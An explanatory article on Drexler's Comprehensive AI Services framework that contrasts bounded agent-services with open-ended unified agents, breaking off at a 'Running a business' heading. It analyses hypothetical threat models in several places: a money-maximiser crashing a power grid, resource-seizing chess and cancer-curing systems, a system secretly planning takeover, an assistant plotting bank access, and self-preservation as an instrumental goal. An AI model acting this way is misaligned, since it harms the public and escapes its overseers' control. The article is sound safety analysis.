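# Bounded agentic services and open-ended unified agents in Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services framework

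## What is Drexler's services framework, and what did it argue against?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), or the services framework, is a model of how artificial intelligence could become general, and even surpass human ability, without being a single machine with its own purposes. In this model, general capability comes from a large collection of task-focused systems, called services, some of which develop new services. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

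Drexler's framework includes AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act toward goals, though readers often take it for a case against them. The abstract of his report describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", and he counts a self-driving car, which plans and acts, among the services. He objected to a system that holds general capabilities and directs them at a persistent, open-ended goal of its own, with no point of completion and no set limit on the time, resources or means that the system may use. Drexler calls such a system an "AGI agent", after artificial general intelligence; "unified agent" is a plainer name for it.

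Drexler's framework includes agents, though this is easy to miss. His preface describes agency as "optional", and one section of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", which a hasty reader may take as a rejection of agents in general. At EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in London in 2018, a questioner asked at what point services with ever higher-level goals would "become agents", as though a system had to be one or the other. Drexler replied that "many services are agent-services".

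### Origin of the report

Drexler wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among people working on AI safety. The finished report reflects this in its forty loosely connected sections, which have full sentences for titles, and in its terminology, which Drexler admits he made only a modest effort to harmonise. He uses several names for the system he argues against, including "AGI agent", "self-transforming agent" and "utility-directed agent", and doesn't define it completely in any single passage. Some of the material is much older. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and the chairman of Drexler's doctoral committee, encouraged him to write up a method for getting trustworthy answers out of untrusted superintelligent systems, but Drexler put it off for more than 25 years.

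The idea Drexler was responding to goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at Oxford, examined the dangers of such a development at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the version Drexler argued against, a single AI system rewrites itself until its abilities far exceed those of humans, then acts on the world to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome.

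Drexler accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible but argued that it would take place across AI technology as a whole, and that no individual system would have to modify itself. AI improves through research and development, which consists of separate technical jobs such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything. If AI can automate human tasks one after another, it can automate these too, and each advance then speeds up the work that leads to the next, much as it already does in a community of human researchers. Drexler pointed to work from 2016 and 2017 in which AI systems had already found superior neural-network designs.

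From this, Drexler drew three propositions, which he called controversial at the time. He argued that unified agents have no natural role in developing general AI, that they would offer no unique and substantial value once general services exist, and that security services built with AI could constrain such agents if they came later. These propositions are compatible with people building unified agents, and Drexler thought they probably would "unless actively prevented", because many have long wanted to.

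Drexler offers the framework as a description of how developers already work, building separate systems for tasks such as translation, face recognition or driving. He also advises them to keep working that way because he thinks it is safer. A reader can accept either the description or the advice and doubt the other.

### What counts as a service

In the report, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A vision system that locates the road for a car's steering software provides a service, just as a program that answers a person's question does. An autonomous system might act without advancing any outside client's aims, in which case it isn't providing a service. Drexler writes that the language of goals and utility functions is more appropriate for such a system.

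The best-known definition adds three bounds. In a summary that shares the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) counts an AI system as a service if it delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. His definition follows a remark in Drexler's conclusions, which describes the three bounds as "typical of services". Shah's version rules out services with open-ended goals by definition, but if the bounds are only typical, someone has to check whether a given system has them.

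Language translation is Drexler's standard example. The result is bounded, because a translator takes in one text and puts out another. So are the resources, since the job uses the computing power allotted to it, and the time, since the job ends with the last word of the output. After that the system has nothing further to pursue. Drexler writes the task as a mathematical function,

T : string → string,

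where a string is a sequence of characters. The same function runs again for the next customer.

These bounds limit the system's task, not its knowledge or skill. A program that translates a chemistry textbook will do better if it understands chemistry, and one that translates novels needs to understand human motives. Drexler imagines a translator that has superhuman knowledge of practically every subject and uses all of it to choose words. In his view, this system would be superintelligent but not an agent. "Superintelligent" here means extremely competent at the assigned task. It does not imply that the system is still learning or can do anything else.

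Building the translator is a separate service. The developer, human or automated, selects a design, trains it on large collections of text, tests it and releases it. That job also has a budget and a deadline. Drexler separates development from application throughout the report. A deployed translator does not have to contain the machinery for making translators, and its developers can test a fixed version before anyone uses it.

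### What "comprehensive" means

In Drexler's framework, a collection of specialised services can achieve general intelligence because some of those services develop new ones. The collection can extend itself to any task, even though no single service can perform every task. When a client wants something that no existing service provides, development services interpret the request, ask for clarification where it is vague, and suggest ways to meet it. They then train a new system or, as Shah notes, combine existing services. Other services test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it based on users' feedback.

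Drexler equates "general intelligence" with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he attributes that ability to the pool of services as a whole. He says that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term "AGI" because people usually used it to mean an AGI agent.

The report often calls the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, a word that Drexler conceded he was probably abusing. He meant that the range of tasks keeps widening and performance on each keeps rising, but he did not claim that the process is ever completed. Services that build AI systems also help build the next generation of such services, a regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite."

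Taken literally, "comprehensive" covers every service the collection could provide, including unwelcome ones, and doesn't predict which services people will request. Drexler says plainly that a collection able to build any AI system could build a unified agent with goals hostile to its makers.

### The portrait of the unified agent

Since the report has no single definition of the unified agent, its portrait has to come from several places. It is one distinct system, directed at goals and able to transform itself. It contains both the means of developing new capabilities and the capabilities that result, so that what the services framework spreads over many visible components happens inside one opaque box. And it pursues, or is apt to pursue, goals that concern the state of the world at large. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in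 Puerto Rico that January, contrasted the two models point by point. The main rows are these:

| | Unified-agent model | Services model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Distinct AI agents | AI services in a network |
| Standard for judging actions | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completion of the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
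| Source of recursive improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research and development |

Some of these rows are more than definitions. For example, the claim that a unified agent would seek resources and autonomy by default is a prediction about its behaviour, and it depends on the idea of instrumental goals explained below.

Drexler thinks the idea of advanced AI as a unified agent owes a good deal to biology. In a table comparing evolved organisms with engineered AI systems, he marks self-modification, continuous existence and "world-oriented agency" (acting in the world for ends of one's own) as necessary for organisms but optional for AI. An animal has to adapt its own body and brain, cannot switch itself off between tasks, and dies if it does not look after itself. A software developer can replace an old version with a new one, start a copy when there is work to do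 and delete it afterwards. Drexler writes that studies of advanced AI have commonly (though "far from universal[ly]") assumed that it will have all three traits, which would make it a unified agent. Engineers could build such a system, but on his account intelligence does not require it.

### Basic concepts

A few technical terms recur in the dispute. The utility function comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices among uncertain prospects meet certain conditions of consistency, then the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function U. For an action a with possible outcomes o, that expected value is

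EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given the action, and added up over all the outcomes. The theorem places no restriction on what the agent cares about. Drexler points out that a system that never acts satisfies the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally or one that acts only once. A translator could have a utility function that covers the quality of a single translation and nothing else. The utility function in the portrait of the unified agent is of a much broader sort, one that ranks future states of the whole world.

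Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A program, which researchers call an agent however modest its task, tries out actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Drexler treats reward as a signal that shapes behaviour during training, rather than something the program enjoys or seeks, and notes that a trained agent can use its skills without receiving any reward. In his account, the training algorithm and the agent it produces are separate, though a designer can merge them into a system that keeps learning while it acts.

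Shah counts reinforcement-learning agents that work in episodes as services, which also suggests that a system can be called an "agent" and still fit the framework. An episode is one run of a task with a start and an end, such as a single game of Go, over which the training process scores the agent's performance.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have terrible aims. Drexler also takes it to mean that a highly intelligent machine might have a very small aim, such as translating one sentence.

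Instrumental goals are subgoals that are useful for many different final goals. Bostrom's list, as Drexler reports it, has five entries:

- self-preservation, because a system that no longer exists cannot pursue a long-term goal
- keeping its goals unchanged, because a system with altered goals would stop working toward the original ones
- greater intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

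The last three all expand what the system can do. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different agents would arrive at such subgoals. Drexler recalls an example Minsky gave him in conversation around 1990, of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess. Because more computing power means better chess, the machine could serve even this narrow, seemingly harmless goal by converting all the resources within reach into chess-playing machinery.

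## Which agents does the framework accept as services?

Drexler's framework accepts any agent with a bounded task, however capable the agent is and however its developers trained it. Drexler writes that agent-services that are "artificial, intelligent, and general are surely useful" and counts them among the comprehensive services, but he asks that their capabilities be stable and bounded.

This position was less obvious in 2019 than it may seem now. The most impressive agents then came from reinforcement learning, and many researchers suspected that this work led away from services and toward single opaque systems that would learn to do everything. Drexler responded to them in several sections of his report.

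### Opaque and curious agents

In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a large neural network. Developers often train the network "end to end", which means that every part, from the raw input to the final output, adjusts together to improve one measure of success. A car trained this way would turn camera images into steering commands without anyone having designed a separate part for spotting pedestrians. By 2019 the approach had produced what Drexler calls "startling advances" in game play, locomotion and the design of neural networks. It also tends to produce black boxes. Developers can observe the inputs and outputs but understand little of what happens in between.

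Drexler accepts black-box agents as services because he thinks developers can bound an agent from outside. They decide what information it receives, what task they train it on, and how much memory and computing power it gets. A network can't use information that never reached it. In his example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. He expects developers to build broad systems from focused parts instead of training one black box for everything, because he predicts that design will perform better. Even if he is wrong about that, an opaque agent with one bounded job is still a service.

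Curious agents seem harder to fit into the framework. Many human tasks are vague, and an agent that gets a reward only after a long chain of correct actions may never reach it. Researchers therefore built agents that explore. In one common method, the training system gives the agent a bonus whenever it reaches a situation it failed to predict, so it keeps seeking unfamiliar situations. Other agents learn a model of their surroundings and use it to test actions in "imagination" before taking them, or they imitate what people do in videos. Such training has no obvious end point. Drexler nevertheless finds it plausible that general learning ability requires something like it, since humans are the only known example of general intelligence and theirs came from open-ended interaction with the world.

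Drexler answers that open-ended training can produce skills for bounded tasks. For example, after an agent has spent a long time exploring a simulated house, its developers could use it to fetch a cup, and the task would end when the cup arrived. He argues that human-like skills don't bring human-like goals with them, and that life goals don't naturally emerge from learning even an unlimited range of bounded tasks. As a fallback, if exploration did produce a dangerous agent, developers could use its abilities to make a more compact system that keeps the useful skills without the dangerous goals. He notes that extracting skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them from experience. This fallback is less reassuring than the main argument, because developers would first have to build the dangerous agent and notice that it was dangerous.

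An agent can fit the framework and still do harm. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going as long as possible. He thinks agents that can act flexibly among people or in the physical world bring special risks, from political manipulation to disruption on the battlefield.

### Developers, training systems and agents

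People who worried about reinforcement learning often pictured a single agent that seeks reward and will do whatever brings more of it. Drexler replaces this picture with three levels. In the case of a program that learns an Atari video game, they would look like this:

- The developers write the learning algorithm, choose the game and decide whether the results are worth keeping.
- The reinforcement-learning system runs copies of the agent in the game, records what happens, and uses the records to produce an improved agent.
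- The trained agent takes in the screen image and chooses joystick moves.

The points scored in the game have a different role at each level. The reinforcement-learning system uses them to adjust the agent, though the trained agent may never receive them. They are not a reward for the system itself, which uses up computing time on every game. Developers consider the scores when deciding whether to keep an algorithm, along with whether it is new or promising.

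A formula makes this easier to see. One of the simplest learning rules is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where s is what the agent observes, a is the action it took, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent gave to that action, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to shift those numbers so that the action becomes more likely next time. R is the reward that followed, and α keeps the steps small. A large reward moves the agent a long way toward repeating the action, and a negative one moves it away. Reward appears only in this update. To choose a move, the agent needs θ and s, and when training stops it can go on choosing moves with no R anywhere in the calculation.

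Drexler also argues that rewards don't behave like utilities. DeepMind trained agents to play many Atari games with very different scoring. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, while scores in some other games reach the tens of thousands. A utility function would have to put all of these on one scale, so that a gain in one game could offset a loss in another. With raw scores, a 1% improvement in a game where the agent scores 50,000 would add 500 points and outweigh anything it could do at Pong. Researchers found that they couldn't simply scale the scores and sum them across games. They had to keep adjusting them for different games and stages of training so that the agent could learn. The learning algorithm uses the adjusted scores to determine which way to change the agent, and they don't measure how much anything is worth.

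So an agent doesn't have to seek reward, and Drexler needs only this point to accept such agents as services. The argument doesn't establish what a particular agent pursues after training, which may differ from the objective its developers set.

He also concedes that reinforcement learning could drive harmful behaviour on a large scale. His example is a system that can read and write on the internet and is trying to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. This system could be trained by the same method as the Atari player, but it falls outside the framework because no amount of money completes its task.

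Game-playing programs are easy to classify as services. A Go program chooses only among legal moves, works within the time and hardware its operators give it, and has nothing left to do once the game ends. It can play far better than any human and still be a service. Unlike Minsky's imagined chess machine, it can't acquire more hardware, because it can act only on the board.

### The self-driving car

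Driving is a harder test, because the car acts in the physical world around other people. The task still has clear limits. The passenger picks the destination, and the car chooses its lane, speed and usually its route, within traffic law and the areas and types of road that its operator and the authorities allow. The trip ends when the passenger gets out, and the next one starts with someone else's request. Drexler imagines a car that steers with the help of superintelligent predictions of which outcomes people would approve of. The user would still choose the destination.

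In Drexler's account, self-driving cars send records of their driving to a central developer, which trains new software on the pooled experience, tests it and sends it to every car. This is usually called "fleet learning". The cars do not learn individually, whereas a human driver learns mostly from their own driving. Drexler's example was Tesla, which at the time was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware.

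The arithmetic strongly favours pooling. If each of N cars covers m miles a day, the fleet needs

t = M / (N · m)

days to gather M miles of experience, so the time falls as 1/N. At 100 miles a day, one car would take more than 7,000 years to gather 270 million miles, and a thousand cars would take a little over seven. The training cost per car also falls as 1/N, because the developer trains the software once and copies it. Human help becomes affordable for the same reason. If a lone car had to ask a person for advice in every situation that was new to it, supervising it might be intolerable, but a large fleet has to ask only once for each common situation. Drexler adds a claim about mistakes: if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, then the chance that any one car ever runs into that error is at most 1/N.

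Central learning also lets developers test each new version, so they can catch routine errors before release and deal with rare ones in later updates. Drexler thought that cars that learned only from their own experience could not compete in performance or safety. If he is right, commercial pressure alone would favour agents that don't change their own software while driving.

Driverless taxis now have a long enough record to show how useful a bounded agent can be. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers, or about 841 fewer crashes in total. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways.

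The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did slightly worse than humans. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. This is also a practical problem for Drexler's framework, which relies on people or other services to monitor an agent in use.

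California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. The department added the restriction to Waymo's permit, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

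These are ordinary failures, in which the cars handled a closure and a police operation badly. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were pursuing anything beyond their trips. The authorities could respond by narrowing the task, and the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. But the episode exposes a weakness in the argument for pooled learning. The 1/N limit on errors holds only if developers correct each error promptly, and the department complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions. When a correction fails, many cars running the same software can repeat the mistake.

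### Learning while running

Drexler says that in standard reinforcement learning, "a trained agent learns nothing by acting". He compares such an agent to a human expert who can't form new long-term memories because of a neurological defect, but who might still solve difficult problems brilliantly. If agents don't learn after training, customers get the same software that the developers tested.

Shah objected in his summary that this doesn't deal with the agents people worry about, which learn or plan after their release. An agent may keep updating its network while it works (online learning). It may use an external memory to carry out its own planning process. Or it may have learned how to learn during training, so that it picks up new tasks even though its network no longer changes.

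Learned learning is the least intuitive of these. Drexler cites two early examples from 2016, one by Yan Duan and colleagues and the other by Jane Wang and colleagues. Both groups trained a network on many related tasks. At each step, the network received its last action and the reward that followed, and it kept an internal state from one step to the next. After training, it could get better at a new task of the same family even with its weights frozen. For example, given a row of slot machines, it could try several, track the payouts in its internal state, and settle on the one that paid best. Such an agent receives reward while it runs and learns by acting.

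Two years after his summary, Shah held the objection more firmly. He agreed that an AI system must learn about a domain before it can act in it, but he saw no reason to expect people to notice the learning. A system could plan to take over the world, read textbooks on whatever subjects the plan required, and act once it was confident of success, without having to practise by trial and error. He thought this could happen even if the developers had used a standard training algorithm.

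Shah's objection refutes the idea that a trained agent behaves in a fixed way, but it is weaker against the claim that such agents are services. A car that finds a road blocked and avoids it for the rest of the trip has learned something, but the trip still ends at the passenger's destination. Developers do lose some of the assurance that testing gave them, because the agent's later actions depend on what it met earlier, and no set of tests can cover every possible history. Drexler's methods of control include a partial remedy, which is to save a version of the system and restart from it, so that developers decide what it retains. This works well for a taxi ride but gives weaker protection when one task runs for days.

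When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, large language models had become the leading form of AI. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he took them as evidence that a system can learn a great deal without acting. This lessened his concern about training curious agents in human-like environments. If models could get their general knowledge from text, developers would need reinforcement learning only for particular tasks, a use he considered less hazardous. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that human raters prefer. He saw it as a case of reward updating a model without becoming the model's goal, since these models don't look for easier conversations to get more reward.

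That reassurance is out of date in one respect, because language models now learn much more by acting than they did in 2023. By 2025, developers were training them with large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and computer use. Much of this training still consists of separate tasks whose results a program can check, so it fits Drexler's description of focused training.

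Most language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 are fixed in Drexler's sense, because their networks don't change while they work and improvements arrive with new releases. They also learn in Shah's sense. A coding agent reads unfamiliar files, runs a program, gets an error message and changes its approach. The record of all this stays in its context, the text that the model processes at each step. After several hours, the context can hold a great deal that no tester saw. It disappears when the job ends unless the software saves notes for next time, in which case the agent that starts the next job is not quite the same as the one its developers tested.

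## What makes an agent's goal open-ended, and where is the line?

Drexler's unified "AGI agent" combines several features that can also occur separately. An agent that saves notes for its next job, for example, has one of these features, but few people would call it dangerous for that reason alone. Considering each feature separately helps show which ones Drexler's objection depends on, and therefore where his framework draws the line.

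### Six properties under one name

Drexler mentions at least six properties, and he stresses different ones in different parts of his report:

- No end time. When he discusses instrumental goals, he limits the problem to "goals of indefinite scope and duration".
- No resource limit. He says that worries about powerful optimisation usually concern "open-ended objectives pursued with weak resource constraints".
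- Unlimited effects. He expects optimisation to reduce risk when objectives are "bounded in space, time, and scope", which suggests that the danger lies in systems that may act anywhere and by any means.
- Persistence. He objects to the assumption that advanced AI must exist continuously "rather than being instantiated on demand", or started up when there is work to do.
- Self-chosen goals. He expects scientific curiosity to encourage people to build agents with "open-ended, self-directed, human-like capabilities".
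- Self-modification. He describes the alternative to services as "a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent".

Limits on time, resources and effects are properties of a task, while persistence, self-chosen goals and self-modification are properties of the system that performs it. A self-modifying program could have a bounded task, such as rewriting its own code overnight to play one game of chess better in the morning, and then stop. A program that never changes or remembers anything might still be given the same unlimited instruction every day.

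Confusingly, Drexler also uses "open-ended" for things he considers harmless, none of which is an open-ended goal in the sense that worries him. He writes that basic AI research "could be open-ended, recursive, and fast, yet non-problematic". Work on algorithms and training methods can continue for as long as someone wants to fund it, but it runs on machines set aside for it, and its products don't affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. He also describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability and defends open-ended learning.

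### The money-maximiser

Drexler's clear example of an open-ended goal is making money. He warns that people may well build "highly-adaptive agents that pursue open-ended goals in the world", such as "money-maximizers", and says that they present "particularly difficult problems". A system that bets on a fall in share prices and then crashes a power grid is such an agent, and it can also use whatever other AI services exist at the time.

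This goal is narrow in the sense that it concerns one number, which can be read from a bank statement. It is open-ended because no balance is high enough to complete it and the instruction doesn't rule out any way of raising the balance. The money-maximiser resembles Minsky's chess machine in this respect. In a related warning, Drexler says that broad knowledge of the world is harmless in a system that translates texts or drives cars, but that similar knowledge could bring enormous risks if it were used for "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations".

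The money-maximiser helps show which of the six properties matter most. Its owner chose its goal, and it doesn't have to modify itself because it can use other AI services. A fixed network with an ordinary database for its plans would be enough. Treating self-modification as the mark of a dangerous agent would therefore miss the case Drexler picks out.

Suppose the owner adds limits one at a time. A deadline wouldn't help much, because a system told to make as much money as possible by Friday could still crash the power grid before then. A limit on its starting funds would help only if it also covered whatever the system earned, borrowed or stole. Restricting its actions makes the biggest difference. If the system can only place trades on one exchange, up to a fixed size, it becomes a trading program. Drexler lists financial trading, along with missile guidance, among the "tactical" tasks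 where he expects competition to favour direct AI control. He doesn't treat trading programs as unified agents, although they also try to make money. Similarly, a spam filter may run for years with no end time, but nobody worries about its goal because it can only move messages between folders.

A task can have a clear end point and still be unsafe. Drexler discusses AI researcher Nate Soares's example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. The task would end once the system found a cure, but Soares pointed out that the instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that people don't have to give the whole task to one system. Many systems could each do part of the research, while people, with help from AI tools, oversee the funding, the experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients.

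Drexler's objection therefore depends mostly on whether a system's resources and effects are limited. An end time matters mainly to his argument about incentives, for example whether a system has anything to gain by preserving itself. He objects to persistence and self-modification for a different reason, which is that a system that keeps changing is hard to test. He describes such a system as "mutable, which is to say, potentially unstable". If a system chose its own goals, nobody outside it would have asked for the work, and it might not be providing a service.

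Drexler has since stated the danger more narrowly. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay he published on his AI Prospects site around the start of 2026, he writes that systems "that persistently pursue unbounded goals" would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves, but he does not include self-modification among these tendencies.

### No bright line

Drexler concedes that the boundary is blurred. He ends his argument that unified agents offer no compelling value by writing that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". In his discussion of risks, he says there is also no bright line "between agents and non-agents".

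The concession about agents and non-agents matters little to Drexler's framework, which accepts many agents as services and so doesn't need to settle whether a thermostat or a translation program is an agent. The concession about safe services and unsafe agents is more serious. Drexler advises developers to build the services and avoid the agents, and to follow this advice they have to know which of the two a given design is.

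The distinction between bounded and open-ended goals is useful even though the boundary is blurred, because some systems clearly fall on one side. A translator has a bounded goal, while an agent that tries to make as much money as possible has an open-ended one. The blur becomes a problem if the systems that people most want to build lie near the boundary, or if a regulator needs a rule for which systems to forbid.

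Drexler responds by calling for research into the conditions that make AI risky. He expects this research to widen the range of designs known to be safe. He wants some researchers to build stable and transparent systems, and others to study agents so that they can recognise unintended agent-like behaviour. One of his questions is which "combinations of agent architectures and tasks" could lead to the dangers associated with unified agents.

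That wording implies that a system's safety depends partly on the goal it is given. One customer might ask a coding agent to fix a single bug, and another might tell the same agent to make money without limit. Even if its developers test it thoroughly on bounded tasks, a customer can still give it an unbounded one.

Drexler expects people to set bounds much as they already do, by specifying a purpose, a scope of action, a budget and the side effects they will permit. Driving software, for example, controls particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer biology would perform experiments in particular laboratories. Someone has to write down such limits for each job and enforce them.

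### Is "service" too vague?

Soon after the report appeared, several AI safety researchers debated whether "service" means anything definite. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the framework with Drexler over several months, worried that it had replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally unclear notion of "service". He thought the idea of a service made sense for the AI of the time but might not for much more powerful systems.

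Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, considered "service" a vaguer term than "AGI". Dai took an AGI to be something that approximates an expected utility maximiser, a description that fits only a small, compact group of possible systems. "Service" covers everything from simple image classifiers to systems that plan strategy, give advice or do AI research, and there is no clear line between the more advanced examples and AGI.

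Shah replied that "expected utility maximiser" is vacuous if one takes it literally, because all behaviour maximises some expected utility. A short construction shows why. Let π be any fixed rule for choosing actions, however silly, and let h be a complete history of what happens. Then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would choose, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π is certain to score 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility even if following π means doing nothing forever.

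Shah thought Dai might have long-term goals in mind, but didn't know how to make that idea precise. He agreed that this idea was crisper than "service", though not by much. Dai admitted he had oversimplified, since a program can reason like a utility maximiser while its goals concern only an abstract world or a short period of time. He then suggested defining an AGI as a system that tries to steer the future according to some preference ordering, using a wide range of abilities. Shah answered that one could describe even a calculator as having preferences, but not usefully. He thought the trained agents of the time seemed to carry out learned behaviour that they couldn't easily adapt to new circumstances. He found it more reasonable to ascribe preferences to the training process and the agent together.

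Dai is right about the word "service". If a service is simply a task that a system performs for a client, then strategic planning is a service, and so is maximising the money in the client's account. The money-maximiser is excluded only if services must be bounded, which Shah's definition requires and Drexler's doesn't. Shah explained in this discussion that by a bounded goal he meant one with a time limit, not a maximum score. A system could reach the highest possible score and still have to work forever to maintain it.

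### Seven systems compared

Scoring particular systems on the six properties avoids some of the argument about what to call them. In this table, "partly" means the answer depends on how the owner sets up the system.

| System | No end time | No resource limit | Unlimited effects | Persistence | Chooses its own goals | Modifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
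| Driving system | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coding agent on a day-long job | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Always-on assistant with memory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Agent told to run a business | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Money-maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |

The translator, the driving system and the chess program have identical rows, although a car can kill someone and a chess program can't. The properties describe how far a task extends, and a system can do serious harm without going beyond its task. Adding up the answers would also be misleading, because the always-on assistant differs from the translator on as many properties as the money-maximiser does, but only the money-maximiser has no limit on either resources or effects.

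### Long jobs

The coding agent is the easiest of the middle cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how large a job such agents can manage. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length means the time people need for the task, so the model may finish much sooner. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that the updated chart adds tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

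If that trend continued, a time horizon of H₀ hours would grow after t months to

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/4) hours,

or eight times its length after a year, so that one working day would become eight. The pace is more certain than the starting point. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less stable: a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A figure of ten hours could then mean anything from about four to 23 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

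Every point on this curve is still a finite number of hours. A job ends when the work is done, when the deadline arrives or when the budget runs out, whichever comes first:

T_end = min(T_done, T_deadline, T_budget).

Making a job longer increases these numbers but doesn't remove them. Building a bridge is a bounded task even if it takes ten years, while an instruction to keep making as much money as possible is open-ended from the start.

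A task has a definite finish when a computer can check the result, as in much of programming. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America calls such tasks "open-ended", but here the word means that success is hard to measure. The task still ends when the model hands in its work. However, if nobody can say when an evaluation is good enough, T_done is unclear, and only a deadline or a budget will stop a model that keeps trying to improve it.

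Longer jobs weaken supervision. An agent with a day's work makes many choices that nobody sees, and it sets itself subgoals along the way, such as installing software or getting access to a server. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described unattended work of this kind in *My agents are working. Are yours?* in January 2026. He set several research agents to work before a dawn hike and read their reports when he was back in phone range. The agents had gone through thousands of papers and written about trends in AI, the price of solar panels and the politics of seatbelts. He estimated that each report would have taken him about a week. He couldn't supervise the agents while he was out of range, but he had chosen their task, and it ended with the reports.

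### Assistants that never switch off

An always-on personal assistant is harder to classify. It might monitor its owner's mail and calendar, remember earlier conversations, and act without waiting for a request. Its work might be a series of small tasks that each end, such as answering a message or moving a meeting. In 2023, Drexler gave the similar example of travel planning, where the bounded task is to make the reservations and people have opportunities to oversee the work. But the assistant might equally have a single task that never ends, such as keeping its owner's affairs in order.

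Whether the assistant's goal is open-ended depends partly on what it remembers from one day to the next. Remembering that its owner likes an aisle seat improves the next booking and need not lead to anything further. Remembering a plan is different, because the assistant can then pursue a goal that isn't part of any single request. For example, it might make a note on Monday to get access to its owner's bank account by the end of the month, and start working toward that on Tuesday.

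The wording of the standing instruction also matters. "Keep my inbox sorted" has no end time, but on most evenings it leaves nothing to do. "Make me as successful as possible" always leaves something to do and doesn't specify which means are acceptable. The same software would resemble a spam filter under the first instruction and be much closer to the money-maximiser under the second.

Clark expected his own agents to become more independent. He planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept, and he imagined agents that would follow "some ever higher level impression of my personality and goals". An agent that works out what its owner probably wants and then assigns itself the job has at least partly begun to choose its goals. Services in Drexler's framework also interpret vague requests, but they act on a request that someone has made.

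### Running a business

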